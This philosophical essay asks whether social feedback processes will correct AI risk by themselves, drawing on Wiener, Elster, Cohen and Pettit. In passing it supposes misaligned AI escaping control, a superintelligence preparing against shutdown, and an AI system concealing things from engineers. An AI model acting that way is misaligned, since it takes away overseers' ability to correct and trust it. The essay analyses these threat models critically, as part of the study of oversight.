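# Will Society Correct AI Risk by Itself? Testing the Arguments

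## The claim that society will correct AI risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) risk is the possibility that AI systems cause grave harm, up to human extinction or a lasting loss of human control over the future. Writers usually sort it by cause, and the survey *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides it into three groups. In misuse, people use AI for harmful ends, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. In misalignment, an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, and a capable enough system might escape their control. Systemic risks arise from the way AI changes a whole society, and some of them build up slowly. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes one of these, gradual disempowerment, in which humanity might lose control of politics, the economy and culture little by little.

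Many people who accept that such dangers exist expect society to deal with them. Asked about extinction by AI in 2016, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, replied, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He suggested that they would then turn the computers off. His reply is a short version of the self-correction claim, which holds that when AI becomes dangerous, existing social processes will bring the danger back to a tolerable level without a special effort. In these processes, customers leave, insurers raise premiums, courts award damages, voters punish governments, and companies protect their reputations.

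### Negative feedback

The model for all of these is the thermostat. When the house is colder than the thermostat's setting, it sends more fuel to the furnace, and when the house is warmer, it cuts the supply. In *Cybernetics* (1948), the book that founded the general study of control and communication, the mathematician Norbert Wiener called this kind of loop negative because it opposes what the system is already doing. Negative feedback is a causal loop in which a departure from some state sets off changes that reduce the departure. In positive feedback, the changes enlarge it, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and the hum grows to a howl.

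A loop can exist and still fail. Wiener's example was a railway signalman, who cannot assume that a switch has moved because he pulled the lever: snow may have jammed it. He needs a telltale in the tower that reports the switch's actual position. The correction must also have the right strength. Wiener worked out the limit for a loop in which the correction arrives after a fixed delay T. In simplified form, if y(t) is the departure at time t, x(t) the disturbance from outside and λ the strength of the correction, then

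y(t) = x(t) − λ · y(t − T).

Suppose one disturbance pushes the system 10 units off course. With λ = 0.5, the later departures are −5, 2.5 and −1.25, so the error dies away. With λ = 1.5, they are −15, 22.5 and −33.75. The second loop has a sensor and a motor and always pushes against the last error it registered, yet each correction makes the error larger. So someone who says only that society has "feedback mechanisms" for AI has said very little about whether they will work.

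### Wiener, Pinker and society as a feedback system

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) applied the idea to human affairs. He defined feedback as control based on actual rather than expected performance, and he thought states and armies need it as much as machines do. One of his examples was the British defeat at Saratoga in the American Revolution. Officials in England drew up orders for one army to meet another but carelessly failed to send them, and no return message revealed the mistake in time.

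In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), the psychologist Steven Pinker drew on Wiener to argue against alarm about AI. On his reading of Wiener, a society's laws, norms, customs, media and institutions are channels that feed back information about its condition and change how it governs itself. A society can therefore make technology serve human purposes if these channels are open. Pinker thought that people who predict technological disaster ignore these channels or badly underrate them. His best evidence was the history of accidents. Western societies around 1900 tolerated very high rates of death and injury in factories, homes and transport. Over the following century, engineers and governments used accident statistics to write regulations and redesign machines, and fatality rates fell by more than 95 percent from their peaks.

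Wiener did not think that large societies correct themselves. In *Cybernetics* he remarked on the body politic's "extreme lack of efficient homeostatic processes", meaning processes by which a system holds itself steady. He rejected the belief that free competition is such a process, arguing that a market is a game with many players and that in most such games coalitions form, betray one another and dissolve without reaching a stable outcome. He made an exception for small, close communities, where neighbours' disapproval will drive out a man who habitually cheats them. In a large society the powerful can protect themselves with wealth, privacy and libel law, and they own the newspapers and radio stations that should warn the public. Wiener answered friends who hoped for more with the fable of the mice who agree that somebody should bell the cat. Others drew on cybernetics for a more favourable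 view of markets. Lewis (2016) reports that, according to several commentators, it helped shape the economist Friedrich Hayek's account of the market as a complex system.

Pinker has better evidence for his cases than Wiener has for his. Wiener's argument about markets assumes ruthless players of perfect intelligence, an abstraction he admitted distorted the facts. The fall in accident deaths that Pinker cites has been measured, and one can trace the feedback loop behind it from injuries to statistics to regulation. But that loop depends on large numbers of small accidents, each of which leaves society intact and able to count them. Its success is weaker evidence about a danger that might do most of its damage the first time, or one that never shows up as an accident. Wiener's point about who controls the information is also still a fair challenge to any proposed loop, including one that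 runs through AI companies.

### Three claims in one

The claim that society will correct AI risk can refer to at least three things: a past regularity, a mechanism, or a forecast of what people will do. Suppose a house has stayed near twenty degrees for ten winters. That is a regularity, and it might be due to a thermostat or to mild winters. Saying that a thermostat controls the heating, after opening the casing and tracing the wires, is a claim about a mechanism. Saying that the owner will light the stove if the room gets cold is a forecast about a person, and it could be true even if the house has no thermostat.

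The AI versions run as follows.

- **Regularity:** societies have always muddled through. The evidence is a list of past dangers and how they ended.
- **Mechanism:** a named process, such as liability law, corrects this kind of danger. The evidence is about how the process works and whether it reaches AI.
- **Forecast:** people will act once they see the danger. The evidence is about what people notice, what they want and what they can still do by then.

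Pinker's essay contains a regularity, a mechanism and a forecast. The regularity is that past prophecies were refuted, and the mechanism is the process that made factories safer, which he supports with accident statistics. The forecast is implicit in his answer to the imagined "Doomsday Computer" ("Don't build one"), which assumes that nobody will. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. A thousand failed prophecies do not show what process made them fail, and we cannot infer from the process that made factories safer whether a government will forgo a powerful weapon.

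Philosophers have examined the forecast most closely. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) presents it as an argument from checkpoints. Before a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than people in nearly every domain) could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and lose the ability to shut it down. People could intervene at each checkpoint, so the argument concludes that humanity is able to prevent the disaster. To support Schmidt's confidence, it also needs the premise that people will recognise the checkpoint and choose to stop.

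The same paper doubts both additions. New AI abilities have often surprised their own developers, and companies under competitive pressure have reason to play down a risk. When an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems, no leading laboratory joined. Checkpoints after a superintelligence exists look even less reliable, since such a system would foresee a shutdown attempt and prepare for it. By 2023, Schmidt had changed his mind and called AI an existential risk, though he was worried about malicious use.

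The opposite error is to predict disaster without accounting for how people would respond as it approached, which the philosopher Stefan Schubert calls sleepwalk bias. The forecast that society will correct AI risk is therefore worth considering, and some of its defenders make it specific enough to check. Matthew Barnett, for example, expects heavy regulation of AI.

### What "naturally" adds

People often say that the correction will come naturally, or that the problem will take care of itself. This adds the condition that the correction must not depend on a special effort by people who are already worried, though it may depend on ordinary work. An insurance assessor who refuses to cover a dangerous product is doing ordinary work, since she would do the same for a faulty boiler. Someone who leaves a career to campaign for a treaty on AI is making a special effort.

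Self-correction is hard to separate from the work of worried people, because they are often part of the process. Campaigners, for example, collect the evidence that regulators later use. The claim that society will correct AI risk is more plausible if it includes this work, but then it is no reason to tell worried people to relax, since the correction partly depends on them. A version that excludes their work would support relaxing, but someone would have to identify corrective processes that work without them. Pinker did not go as far as this second version, at least for politics. He wrote, "It's not that political freedom takes care of itself", and urged vigilance about norms and laws.

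### The argument by premises

The usual case for the claim has four steps.

1. Societies have survived many dangers.
2. Protective feedbacks best explain this.
3. Those feedbacks cover AI.
4. So society will correct AI risk.

Step 1 is the claim that societies regularly correct the dangers they face. The historical record is relevant evidence, but it is incomplete because no one survived to record the dangers that killed everyone. Any count also needs to include the societies that failed.

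Step 2 moves from the regularity to a mechanism, and most of the philosophical problems arise here. Feedback would produce a record of survival, but so would luck, a run of dangers that were never very large, or the special efforts of alarmed people. Evidence that a particular process detected and reduced a particular danger would favour feedback over these other explanations. For safeguards that no one has yet needed, the evidence could instead come from testing how they behave.

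Step 3 concerns whether society's ability to correct other risks carries over to AI. The relevant evidence is how markets, courts, insurers, governments and AI companies behave when the danger is AI, especially whether warnings reach them early enough and whether they still function once AI systems do much of their work. Wiener distrusted this kind of step in general. When economists said that modern inventions differ from older ones only in degree, he answered that a medicinal dose of strychnine also differs from a fatal one only in degree.

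Even if all three premises are true, step 4 does not strictly follow. A feedback loop can cover a danger but still act too late, or too strongly, like the loop with λ = 1.5. The premises make the conclusion more or less probable, depending on how well the loop suits the danger.

### Which routes to survival depend on self-correction

Humanity might also survive AI for reasons unrelated to feedback. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne sort the ways humanity could survive into four stories. In technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. In cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful. In alignment, extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals give them no reason to destroy us. In oversight, some of these systems have goals that do give them reason to destroy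 us, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Technical plateau needs no correction by anyone. If it is true, optimists are right about the outcome, and the self-correction claim gets no credit.

Cultural plateau depends most on the claim that society will correct AI risk. Cappelen and colleagues describe three ways to a ban: reflection and public debate, persuasion by AI systems themselves, and accidents that act as warning shots. Their precedent for the first is the end of chattel slavery, which took decades of organised campaigning and so hardly counts as natural. Accidents are closer to automatic correction, but large accidents are less likely than small ones, which persuade few people. The accident must also clearly come from an AI system and have no easy technical fix. The *Hindenburg* fire ended the development of airships, but no country has banned cars, which kill over a million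 people a year. (The self-correction claim requires less than a ban, and the decline in transport deaths that Pinker cites is a kind of correction.) In a later reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that using an accident to win a ban would mean working "very hard" once it happened, which is the special effort that the word "naturally" excludes.

Companies have a commercial reason to build systems that do what customers ask, so some alignment work gets done even if no one fears catastrophe. The philosophers doubt that this would be enough. If a laboratory built powerful systems that ignored humanity and left the Earth, they argue, developers would go back to working on systems they could exploit, because the episode would not provide enough negative feedback to stop them.

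Oversight is designed as a feedback loop, with a detector and an off switch, but someone has to build it, and Cappelen and colleagues expect that to be expensive. Prompted by the philosopher Leonard Dung, they later accepted a fifth story, in which well-aligned AI systems restrain misaligned ones. This could happen without anyone planning it, but it fails if the misaligned systems are stronger or if the two sides fight instead of bargaining.

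The framework also gives a rough measure of how much rides on self-correction. The four stories work as layers of protection, and humanity is destroyed only if all of them fail:

P(destruction) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄),

where each p is the chance that a layer holds, given that the layers before it have failed. With every p at 0.5 the result is 6.25 percent. With every p at 0.9 it is one in ten thousand, and at 0.1 it is about 66 percent. Now take cultural plateau away by setting p₂ to zero. The middle estimate doubles to 12.5 percent and the optimist's rises tenfold, to one in a thousand, while the pessimist's goes only from 66 to 73 percent. So the people with most reason to check the self-correction claim are those whose optimism rests on it. The true effect could be larger, because a society that fails to recognise the danger will probably also fail to pay for oversight.

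Two of the layers can also work against each other. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI system capable of destroying a small city. A safety technology stops it, which prevents an accident that might have led to a ban, so development continues. Some years later, a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

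## What it takes to explain something by its benefits

People who say that protective feedbacks account for society's survival often add that courts, insurers and regulators have lasted because they protect us. This is a functional explanation, which explains why something exists or persists by the benefit it brings. Even people who distrust such explanations commonly use them. Jackson (2002), in *Functional explanation in economics*, found unacknowledged ones throughout his discipline. For example, many economists start from a theorem that perfectly competitive markets are efficient, then use that efficiency to explain why market economies are superior. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about what would justify explaining something by its benefits.

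### Why these explanations look backward

An ordinary causal explanation cites an earlier event, as when we say a barn burned because lightning struck it. Functional explanations seem to cite a later effect instead. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa (2025), in *How to Make a Functionalist Argument*, reduce them to the template "X is there because it does F". For example, cats have sharp claws because sharp claws catch prey. But a cat has its claws before it catches anything, so how can the catching explain the claws?

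Natural selection can explain a trait by its benefits without putting an effect before its cause. Some ancestral cats happened to have sharper claws than others. They caught more prey and raised more kittens, which inherited the claws. Cats today therefore have sharp claws because sharp claws helped their ancestors catch prey. This kind of explanation requires that the trait varies, that its effect makes a difference to survival or reproduction, and that offspring inherit it. It does not explain how the first sharp claw arose, since selection can only work on variants that already exist. The benefit need not go to the animal. A bulldog's squashed face does nothing for the dog, but it spread because breeders liked it.

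Darwin's answer is hard to apply to whole societies. Societies are few, they do not reproduce, and, as Jackson points out, even their deepest changes are rarely as sudden and final as an organism's death. So someone who thinks courts exist because they keep society safe has to identify a mechanism that explains courts the way natural selection explains claws.

### Hempel and the artificial heart

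In 1959 the philosopher of science Carl Hempel asked whether a functional explanation could be a valid deduction, which he thought a scientific explanation should be. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, goes through Hempel's argument with the example of the heart. In slightly simplified form it runs:

1. This animal is working properly.
2. It can work properly only if something carries nutrients to its tissues and waste away from them.
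3. A beating heart would do that.
4. So this animal has a beating heart.

The conclusion does not follow, because something other than a heart might move the blood. Changing step 3 to "only a beating heart would do that" would make the argument valid, but step 3 would then be false, since surgeons have kept patients alive with artificial pumps. A pump is a functional equivalent of the heart, meaning a different thing that brings the same benefit. The most we can deduce is that the animal has something that circulates its blood.

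Equivalents are common in social life. If a town has gone two centuries without burning down, something must have kept its fires small, but it could have been a fire brigade, a building code, stone houses or a wet climate. We therefore can't infer from the town's survival that it had a fire brigade.

Cummins thinks that even a valid argument that something is there can fail to explain why it is there. We can deduce a building's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow does not explain why the building is there. Similarly, we can infer that a plant contains chlorophyll from the fact that it photosynthesises. This inference is good, but it works because chlorophyll explains photosynthesis, not the other way round.

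*Functional explanation and the problem of functional equivalence* argues that selection does not escape Hempel's objection, because a history of selection for an effect still leaves open why this trait spread and not another with the same effect. I think part of the answer is often that the other trait never appeared, but that is a fact about the trait's history, and we can't learn it from the trait's function.

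### Stinchcombe's loop

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe proposed a way to justify the backward-looking part. In *Constructing Social Theories* (1968), he called an explanation functional when the consequences of a behavior or social arrangement are "essential elements of the causes of that behavior". A benefit can be among the causes of an arrangement if there is a causal loop between them. Stinchcombe's loop has three parts: a condition that stays roughly steady, an activity that supports it, and a tension that disturbs the condition.

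One of his examples was the anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski's account of magic in the Trobriand Islands. Islanders who fished in the sheltered lagoon, where the catch was reliable, used no magic. Those who fished on the open sea, which was dangerous and uncertain, performed elaborate rituals. The loop runs like this:

1. The open sea makes the catch and the fishermen's safety uncertain (the tension).
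2. Uncertainty lowers their confidence (the condition).
3. Anxious fishermen perform more ritual (the activity).
4. The ritual calms them, so their confidence recovers and they keep the ritual.

This claim is more specific than "magic is good for morale" because it predicts that ritual will be heaviest where the danger is greatest, which we can check by observation.

A little algebra shows what to look for in general. Let t be the rise in tension, h the change in the condition and s the change in the activity. Suppose each unit of activity raises the condition by a, each unit of tension lowers it by b, and each unit of shortfall calls forth c units of activity:

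h = a·s − b·t

s = −c·h

Substituting the second line into the first gives

h = −b·t / (1 + a·c).

If a = b = 1, c = 9 and tension rises by 10, the condition falls by only 1, because activity rises by 9. Without the loop (c = 0), the condition would fall by 10. These equations describe where the loop settles and leave out the delay that worried Wiener. A loop this strong would have to respond quickly to settle at all.

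If tension then rises by 20, activity goes up by 18 and the condition falls by 2. Someone who compared the two cases without measuring tension would see more activity alongside a slightly worse condition, and might conclude that the activity does harm. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa similarly point out that a good thermostat hides the furnace's effect on room temperature by removing most of the variation in that temperature. A steady condition is therefore poor evidence for or against a loop, as it was in the house that stayed near twenty degrees for ten winters.

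### Elster's five conditions

Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, thought that most functional explanations in social science were bad, and he wanted a standard that would show why. In *Explaining Technical Change* (1983) he held that a function Y, for a group Z, explains an institution or pattern of behaviour X if and only if:

1. Y is an effect of X;
2. Y is beneficial for Z;
3. Y is unintended by the actors who produce X;
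4. Y, or at least the causal relation between X and Y, is unrecognised by the actors in Z;
5. Y maintains X by a causal feedback loop that passes through Z.

His main complaint was about the fifth condition. Writers would show that an institution benefited somebody and then assume a loop without demonstrating one. He was making the missing-mechanism argument, that a benefit doesn't explain something until someone shows how the benefit causes it to exist or persist.

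Conditions 3 and 4 separate functional explanation from the ordinary kind, in which people do something because they want the result. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa call these two conditions an enormous mistake. When a behavior keeps producing a benefit, at least some of the people involved usually notice, so hardly anything meets the conditions. They even rule out simple learning from reward, since a person who repeats a rewarded action has usually noticed the reward. They also make bad theories harder to refute, because a theorist can always say that the people involved do not know their real reasons. I think this criticism is right but does not undermine condition 5.

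### A case that passes: rules of thumb in competing firms

Economists often assume that firms maximise profits. But researchers who study firms tend to find managers following rules of thumb, such as adding a fixed percentage to cost. Why might firms behave as if they had calculated the most profitable policy when nobody there has done so?

In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian argued that competition could produce the same results as calculation. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which had petrol stations. An observer who knew which road that was could predict where the travellers would later be found, although none of them had planned anything. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter developed the idea into a full theory in 1982. In their account, firms carry routines much as organisms carry genes, and firms with profitable routines grow.

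Suppose firms with a good pricing rule hold a tenth of an industry's capital and earn 10 percent a year, while firms with a poor rule hold the rest and earn 2 percent. All of them reinvest what they earn. After 30 years the firms with the good rule hold about 52 percent of the capital, and after 60 years about 91 percent, even if no manager understands why the rule works.

Elster accepted this as the right kind of explanation. Profit is an effect of the rule (1) and benefits the firms (2). Managers need not have adopted the rule for that reason (3) or know that it is the source of their profits (4). The rule brings profit, profit brings growth, and growth means more business is done under the rule, which completes the loop (5). Condition 4 fails if firms imitate a successful rival because they can see what made it successful, since they have then recognised the benefit. The case meets all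 five conditions only if the rule spreads through growth, takeovers and bankruptcy.

These numbers also imply that the explanation works only if the market rewards the same rule for decades. If technology or demand changes every ten years so that a different rule pays best, the good rule will have reached only about 19 percent of the capital when the change comes, and competition will not have finished sorting firms for the old conditions.

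An unplanned process can also settle by itself into a lasting pattern that is bad and that nobody wants. In *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered*, Curren (1987) discusses a model by the economist Thomas Schelling in which 35 white and 35 black residents live along a line in random order. Each wants only to avoid being in the minority among the nearest houses, and anyone dissatisfied moves to the nearest place that meets this condition. After two rounds of moving, everyone is satisfied and the residents form six segregated clusters. The clusters are stable, although no one chose segregation.

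Curren also distinguishes describing how a pattern arose, stage by stage, from explaining why it lasts. Explaining why it lasts requires showing how its parts hold each other in place now, as one would explain a car engine by what the carburettor and the ignition do for each other. Many histories of successful institutions describe how the institutions arose without explaining why they last.

### A case that fails: social stratification

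In 1945 the sociologists Kingsley Davis and Wilbert Moore tried to explain why every known society is unequal. They argued that some positions matter more than others and need scarce talent or long training, and that people will not make the effort to fill them without greater rewards. They concluded that inequality is "an unconsciously evolved device" for drawing able people into important jobs.

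If Davis and Moore were right about the benefit, conditions 1 and 2 would hold. (Critics doubted even the benefit, since inherited wealth also keeps talented poor people out of those jobs.) The word "unconsciously" covers conditions 3 and 4. But Davis and Moore did not explain how the benefit causes inequality to continue.

Two mechanisms might fill the gap. Perhaps societies that paid their doctors badly collapsed and more unequal societies took their place, but then we would need a record of such collapses. Or perhaps employers raise pay when they cannot fill a post. That is a real feedback loop, and economists can test it, but it explains differences in wages, not why the children of landowners inherit land. An obvious rival explanation is that people with wealth and power use them to keep both, which would preserve inequality whether or not it helped anyone else.

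The theory was also open to circular reasoning. If a job's high pay is the evidence that it is important, then the claim that important jobs pay well cannot be false. Something similar can happen with safeguards, when people count an institution as protective because society has survived and then explain society's survival by its protective institutions.

### Cohen's reply: the law before the mechanism

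The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought Elster asked for too much, and argued that we can have good evidence for a functional explanation without knowing its mechanism. Cohen needed such explanations for his 1978 defense of Marx's theory of history, since Marx seems to explain economic and political arrangements by what they do for production or for a ruling class.

His central notion was a consequence law, which has the form

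if (A would bring about B), then A comes to exist.

One of his examples was the size of factories. Suppose that in industry after industry, factories grow when growth would cut costs and stay small when it would not. An observer could establish this without knowing whether managers had worked out the savings in advance or small factories had simply gone bankrupt, and would still have good reason to say that factories grew *because* growth would cut costs. Before anyone builds a larger factory, it is already true that one would be cheaper to run. This earlier fact explains the growth, so the explanation does not require an effect to come before its cause.

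Cohen's best support came from biology. Before Darwin, naturalists had seen how closely animals' bodies fit their ways of life. They could reasonably believe that ducks have webbed feet because webbed feet help them swim, although nobody knew how a trait's usefulness could cause animals to have it. Darwin discovered the mechanism. By Elster's standard, the naturalists were not justified in believing in the connection until he did, which seems too harsh. Medicine has many similar cases. For example, doctors knew that aspirin relieved pain some seventy years before anyone worked out how.

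So it is reasonable to believe in a functional explanation before finding its mechanism. But naturalists of the same period, who knew that traits were useful but not that selection made them so, could not tell that selection would be too slow to save a species whose surroundings changed too fast. Thomas Jefferson, for example, believed that the economy of nature had kept every kind of animal from dying out, and he thought that mammoths might still be living in the unexplored parts of North America. Cohen's argument therefore supports explanations of what has already happened much more than forecasts about new conditions.

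### Third causes

Elster answered that a consequence law might hold even when the benefits don't cause the thing they are meant to explain. For example, a survey might find that factories have a safety committee in just those cases where one would reduce accidents. Strong trade unions could be the reason both that the committees exist and that they are useful. Where the union is strong, workers feel safe reporting hazards, so a committee would be effective. The union also demands a committee, but it does so to get its members into meetings with management rather than to reduce accidents.

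Elster also worried about pre-emption. A factory might have been about to set up a committee because of its benefits when new legislation required one. This case fits the consequence law, but the factory set up the committee because of the legislation rather than its benefits. Elster thought only a closer look at the mechanism could rule out such cases.

Harold Kincaid, a philosopher of social science, thinks that this overstates what we need. He takes a functional explanation to claim that A causes B and that A persists because it causes B. We can test both claims as we test other causal claims. To test the second, we see whether A lasts where it produces B and disappears where it does not, while holding other likely causes fixed. In the factory survey, we would compare factories whose unions are equally strong. Cases in which the benefit stops and everything else stays the same are especially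 helpful. For example, forestry agencies stopped staffing many fire lookout towers once aircraft could spot fires sooner, which is some evidence that the lookouts had been there because they spotted fires. In *Functional explanation and evolutionary social science*, Kincaid argues that functional explanations are widespread in some of the best current social science and are sometimes compelling.

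I think Kincaid is right that third causes are a problem for causal claims in general, and that researchers often solve it without finding a mechanism. Epidemiologists established that smoking causes lung cancer well before biologists could trace the steps, because they could compare many thousands of smokers and non-smokers. There are plenty of factories to compare too. But there are very few civilisations, and none has yet had an AI system more capable than its people. With so few cases to compare, a mechanism is most of the evidence we can get, so Elster's demand for one is reasonable here.

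In *Functional Explanation and Metaphysical Individualism*, Schwartz (1993) criticises both Elster and Cohen. Elster used his emphasis on mechanisms to argue that Marxists should give up functional explanation. Schwartz argues that this emphasis provides a better defence of functional explanation than Cohen's laws, which cannot adequately account for it. This seems right about the firms, where the loop explains why the rule spread and a bare law would not. Elster also objected that functional explanations commit us to strange collective beings with purposes of their own. Schwartz thinks this objection works only if we deny that there are social phenomena, which is hard to accept.

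### Why a thing is there and how it works

Much of this dispute is about why something exists. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa point out that people who talk about functions are often asking how something works, and answering that question requires different evidence. They sort functional arguments into four kinds, two about why something exists and two about how it works.

One can explain why a thing is there by tracing how its effects actually led people or circumstances to keep or copy it. One can also build a simplified model of how things of that kind would arise, as theorists have done for conventions such as driving on one side of the road. One can explain how a system works, such as a ship's navigation crew, by taking it apart and showing what each piece contributes. Another kind of explanation shows how something keeps reaching a goal despite disturbances. A process that does this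 must correct its errors and be able to reach the goal by more than one route. It needs a goal, a monitor that compares conditions with the goal, and an effector that acts on the difference.

The self-correction claim is of this last kind because it is about how society works, whatever the reason its parts exist. Police use fingerprints to identify people, though fingerprints did not evolve for that purpose. Similarly, a court could restrain an AI company even if courts developed to settle disputes over land. An optimist therefore does not need to show that any institution exists *because* it protects us, and most of Hempel's and Elster's objections to that sort of claim do not apply to his argument.

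He does need to show that there are working parts, and the goal has to belong to a particular person or organisation, such as an insurer that wants to limit its losses or an inspector who enforces an exposure limit. It cannot belong to "society". Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa trace much of functionalism's bad reputation to the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who held that societies respond to strain with self-correcting mechanisms, much as a warm-blooded animal responds to cold. But an animal has organs that keep its body temperature steady, whereas a society is made up of people and organisations whose goals often conflict.

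If a ritual or a rule works, that is only circumstantial evidence that it exists for that reason, but if it doesn't work, that can't be why it exists. For example, when a firm adopts a safety policy that nobody follows, the policy's effect on safety does not explain why the firm has it. More likely the firm wanted to look respectable or to protect itself in court.

An institution's history is therefore weak evidence that it will work on AI. The philosopher Philip Pettit has defended functional explanations of arrangements whose benefits played no part in their history. Such explanations can give us reason to expect an arrangement to last, but that alone doesn't suggest it will control a new danger.

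Deliberate regulation shows why the two questions should be kept apart. When a legislature passes a law to prevent accidents, it intends and recognises the benefit. Explaining the law by that benefit therefore fails Elster's third and fourth conditions and is not a functional explanation in his sense. Jackson allows for more kinds of case, in which people intend a benefit from the start, notice it later and keep the arrangement for that reason, or never notice it. Much safety law probably belongs to the first two kinds, where it is clear how the benefit explains the law.

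But the intention behind a law explains only why the law exists. Cummins gives the example of a sundial, whose pointer is there because somebody believed it would cast a useful shadow. They would have put it there for the same reason if they had been wrong. People have also made amulets against ghosts because they believed the amulets would work. A law that requires companies to report AI accidents may exist because legislators sincerely wanted to prevent accidents, but it will prevent them only if companies file the reports, somebody reads them, and that reader can make a company change what it does.

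## Safeguards that have not yet been needed, and how to test for them

An optimist about AI can accept much of the missing-mechanism argument and still think that society is well protected, because many safeguards do nothing until something goes wrong. A lifeboat may hang unused on a ship for thirty years and still make the passengers safer the whole time. If society has similar safeguards for AI, we should not expect to have seen them in use.

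*Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes* (Pettit, 2000) gives the best philosophical defence of this kind of reasoning, extending an argument Pettit first published in 1996. He calls the missing-mechanism argument the problem of the empty black box and accepts it for most of the classic examples in social science, with exceptions such as the competing firms. But he thinks a benefit can explain something other than why an institution exists.

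### The ball, the golf club and the sex ratio

Pettit imagines a ball rolling in a straight line between posts. The posts would send the ball back to its path if something pushed it sideways, but nothing does, so the ball never touches them. The posts explain why the ball would have kept to its line if a gust of wind had struck it, but not why it began to roll straight or why it is still doing so. The ball's path has resilience, the capacity of a pattern to be restored after disturbances, including ones that have not happened. The posts are a standby mechanism, a corrective process that does nothing until a disturbance occurs.

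Pettit's social example is the golf club. Suppose golf clubs spread simply because people enjoy hitting a small ball a long way. The clubs also happen to be expensive and close to the city, so well-off members make useful business contacts there. Now suppose the fees rise sharply. As members reconsider whether to stay, they notice what the contacts are worth to them. Most stay, and those who leave find that they have lost out. The clubs survive an increase that might have emptied a club that offered only golf. Pettit calls this virtual selection, because the clubs have not been selected for the benefits they bring members but would be if they came under threat.

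He points out that biologists already explain things this way. R. A. Fisher, for example, explained why many species have about as many males as females. Every animal has one father and one mother, so if a population of 20 females and 80 males produces 200 young, the females average 10 young each and the males 2.5. A daughter therefore gives her parents four times as many grandchildren as a son does. Parents with an inherited tendency to produce daughters leave more descendants, and the share of females rises until the advantage disappears at 1:1. Fisher's explanation shows that any departure from this ratio would reverse itself, but not how the ratio first became equal.

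The self-correction claim is about resilience, so it can be true even if courts and insurers have never had to control AI, as long as they would if AI became dangerous.

### Resilience is not safety

A society can be very good at restoring something harmful. One of Pettit's examples is slavery in the American South. Slave-holders defended it largely in religious terms, but their economic interests would lead them to protect it whenever someone challenged it. This helps to explain why slavery outlasted every challenge before the Civil War.

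Another of his examples is harsh criminal sentencing. When the media report an outrageous crime, the public gets angry, and politicians who want to be re-elected have to share that anger. The only way to show it in a television sound bite is to call for harsher penalties. Suppose a government follows criminology research and shortens sentences, and crime falls overall. Eventually someone will still commit an outrageous crime, and the harsh sentences will come back.

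This loop reliably keeps punishment severe, and would do so even if severity increased crime. A similar loop for AI might limit public anger. Each scandal would produce hearings and a new law, and the anger would fade whether or not the law made AI safer.

### When nobody gains by acting alone

Golf clubs recover because each member who leaves bears the loss personally, but many benefits don't work this way. Pettit considers the theory that inequality draws people into important jobs. He observes that if inequality declined, everyone might notice the loss, but no individual could do anything about it. He argues that such a pattern is resilient only if a central agency, such as a government, would restore it, and he leaves open whether a government would.

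Dangers from AI can have the same structure. Suppose ten AI companies can each spend 3 units on precautions. Each company's precautions make a shared disaster less likely, which is worth 1 unit to every company, including the one that took them. If all ten take precautions, each spends 3 and gains 10. But whatever the others do, a company that takes precautions spends 3 to gain 1 for itself, so all ten may skip the precautions even if they agree about the danger. A regulator could solve the problem by fining companies more than 2 units for skipping them.

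Pettit's condition is slightly too strict. If a company had more at stake, so that its precautions were worth 4 units to itself, it would take them without being told. Small groups can also manage without a government. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented Swiss villagers and Turkish fishermen who shared pastures and fishing grounds for years under rules they enforced themselves. The villagers could check on each other by counting cows. AI companies would find this harder because they do much of their most advanced work in secret.

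Where a central agency is necessary, it helps only if it finds out about the danger and has some reason to act. Even then, a national regulator may have no way to fine a company abroad.

### How to know that an unused safeguard works

As with the house that stayed near twenty degrees, an undisturbed history is no evidence of whether there are posts, because the ball would roll along the same path with or without them. But if the ball has been pushed, its path can be strong evidence. If each push would knock an unguarded ball off course half the time and a guarded ball never, then staying on course through ten pushes is 1,024 times more probable with posts than without.

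People have good reasons to trust some safeguards they have never used. We trust a ship's lifeboat because the crew has lowered it in a drill, an inspector has checked the ropes, and boats of the same design have saved people from other ships. We can study institutions in the same ways. Officials can rehearse an emergency, a lawyer can read a statute to check whether a regulator may order a company to switch off an AI system, and historians can find out how similar powers worked in other industries.

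Passing tests is only limited evidence that a safeguard will work. If a safeguard passes n independent trials without failing, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, so even 30 trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of 10 percent. The trials also have to resemble the real emergency, since a safeguard that passes every mild test may fail under much greater stress.

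Pettit relies on more general evidence. He thinks people mostly follow custom, but that "alarm bells" make them consider their own interests when custom threatens to seriously harm those interests. This fails if the alarm doesn't ring or if people ignore it. He lists plausible alarms, such as an unfamiliar situation, a bad past experience, or seeing one's peers do better. He admits that whether people heed them is an empirical question, and his evidence that they do is two thousand years of received opinion that few people resist temptation. That opinion is fair evidence that people look after themselves, but much weaker evidence that they will look after an interest they share with everyone else.

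Whether people raise an alarm may also depend on how they describe what they see. *Symposium on explanations and social ontology 1* (Ferejohn, 2003) discusses an earlier book in which Pettit held that a genuine causal explanation of an action must follow how people actually deliberate, using the concepts of their culture. Engineers who find that an AI system has concealed something from them will probably fix the problem and carry on if they call it a "bug", but they might stop the project if they call it "deception".

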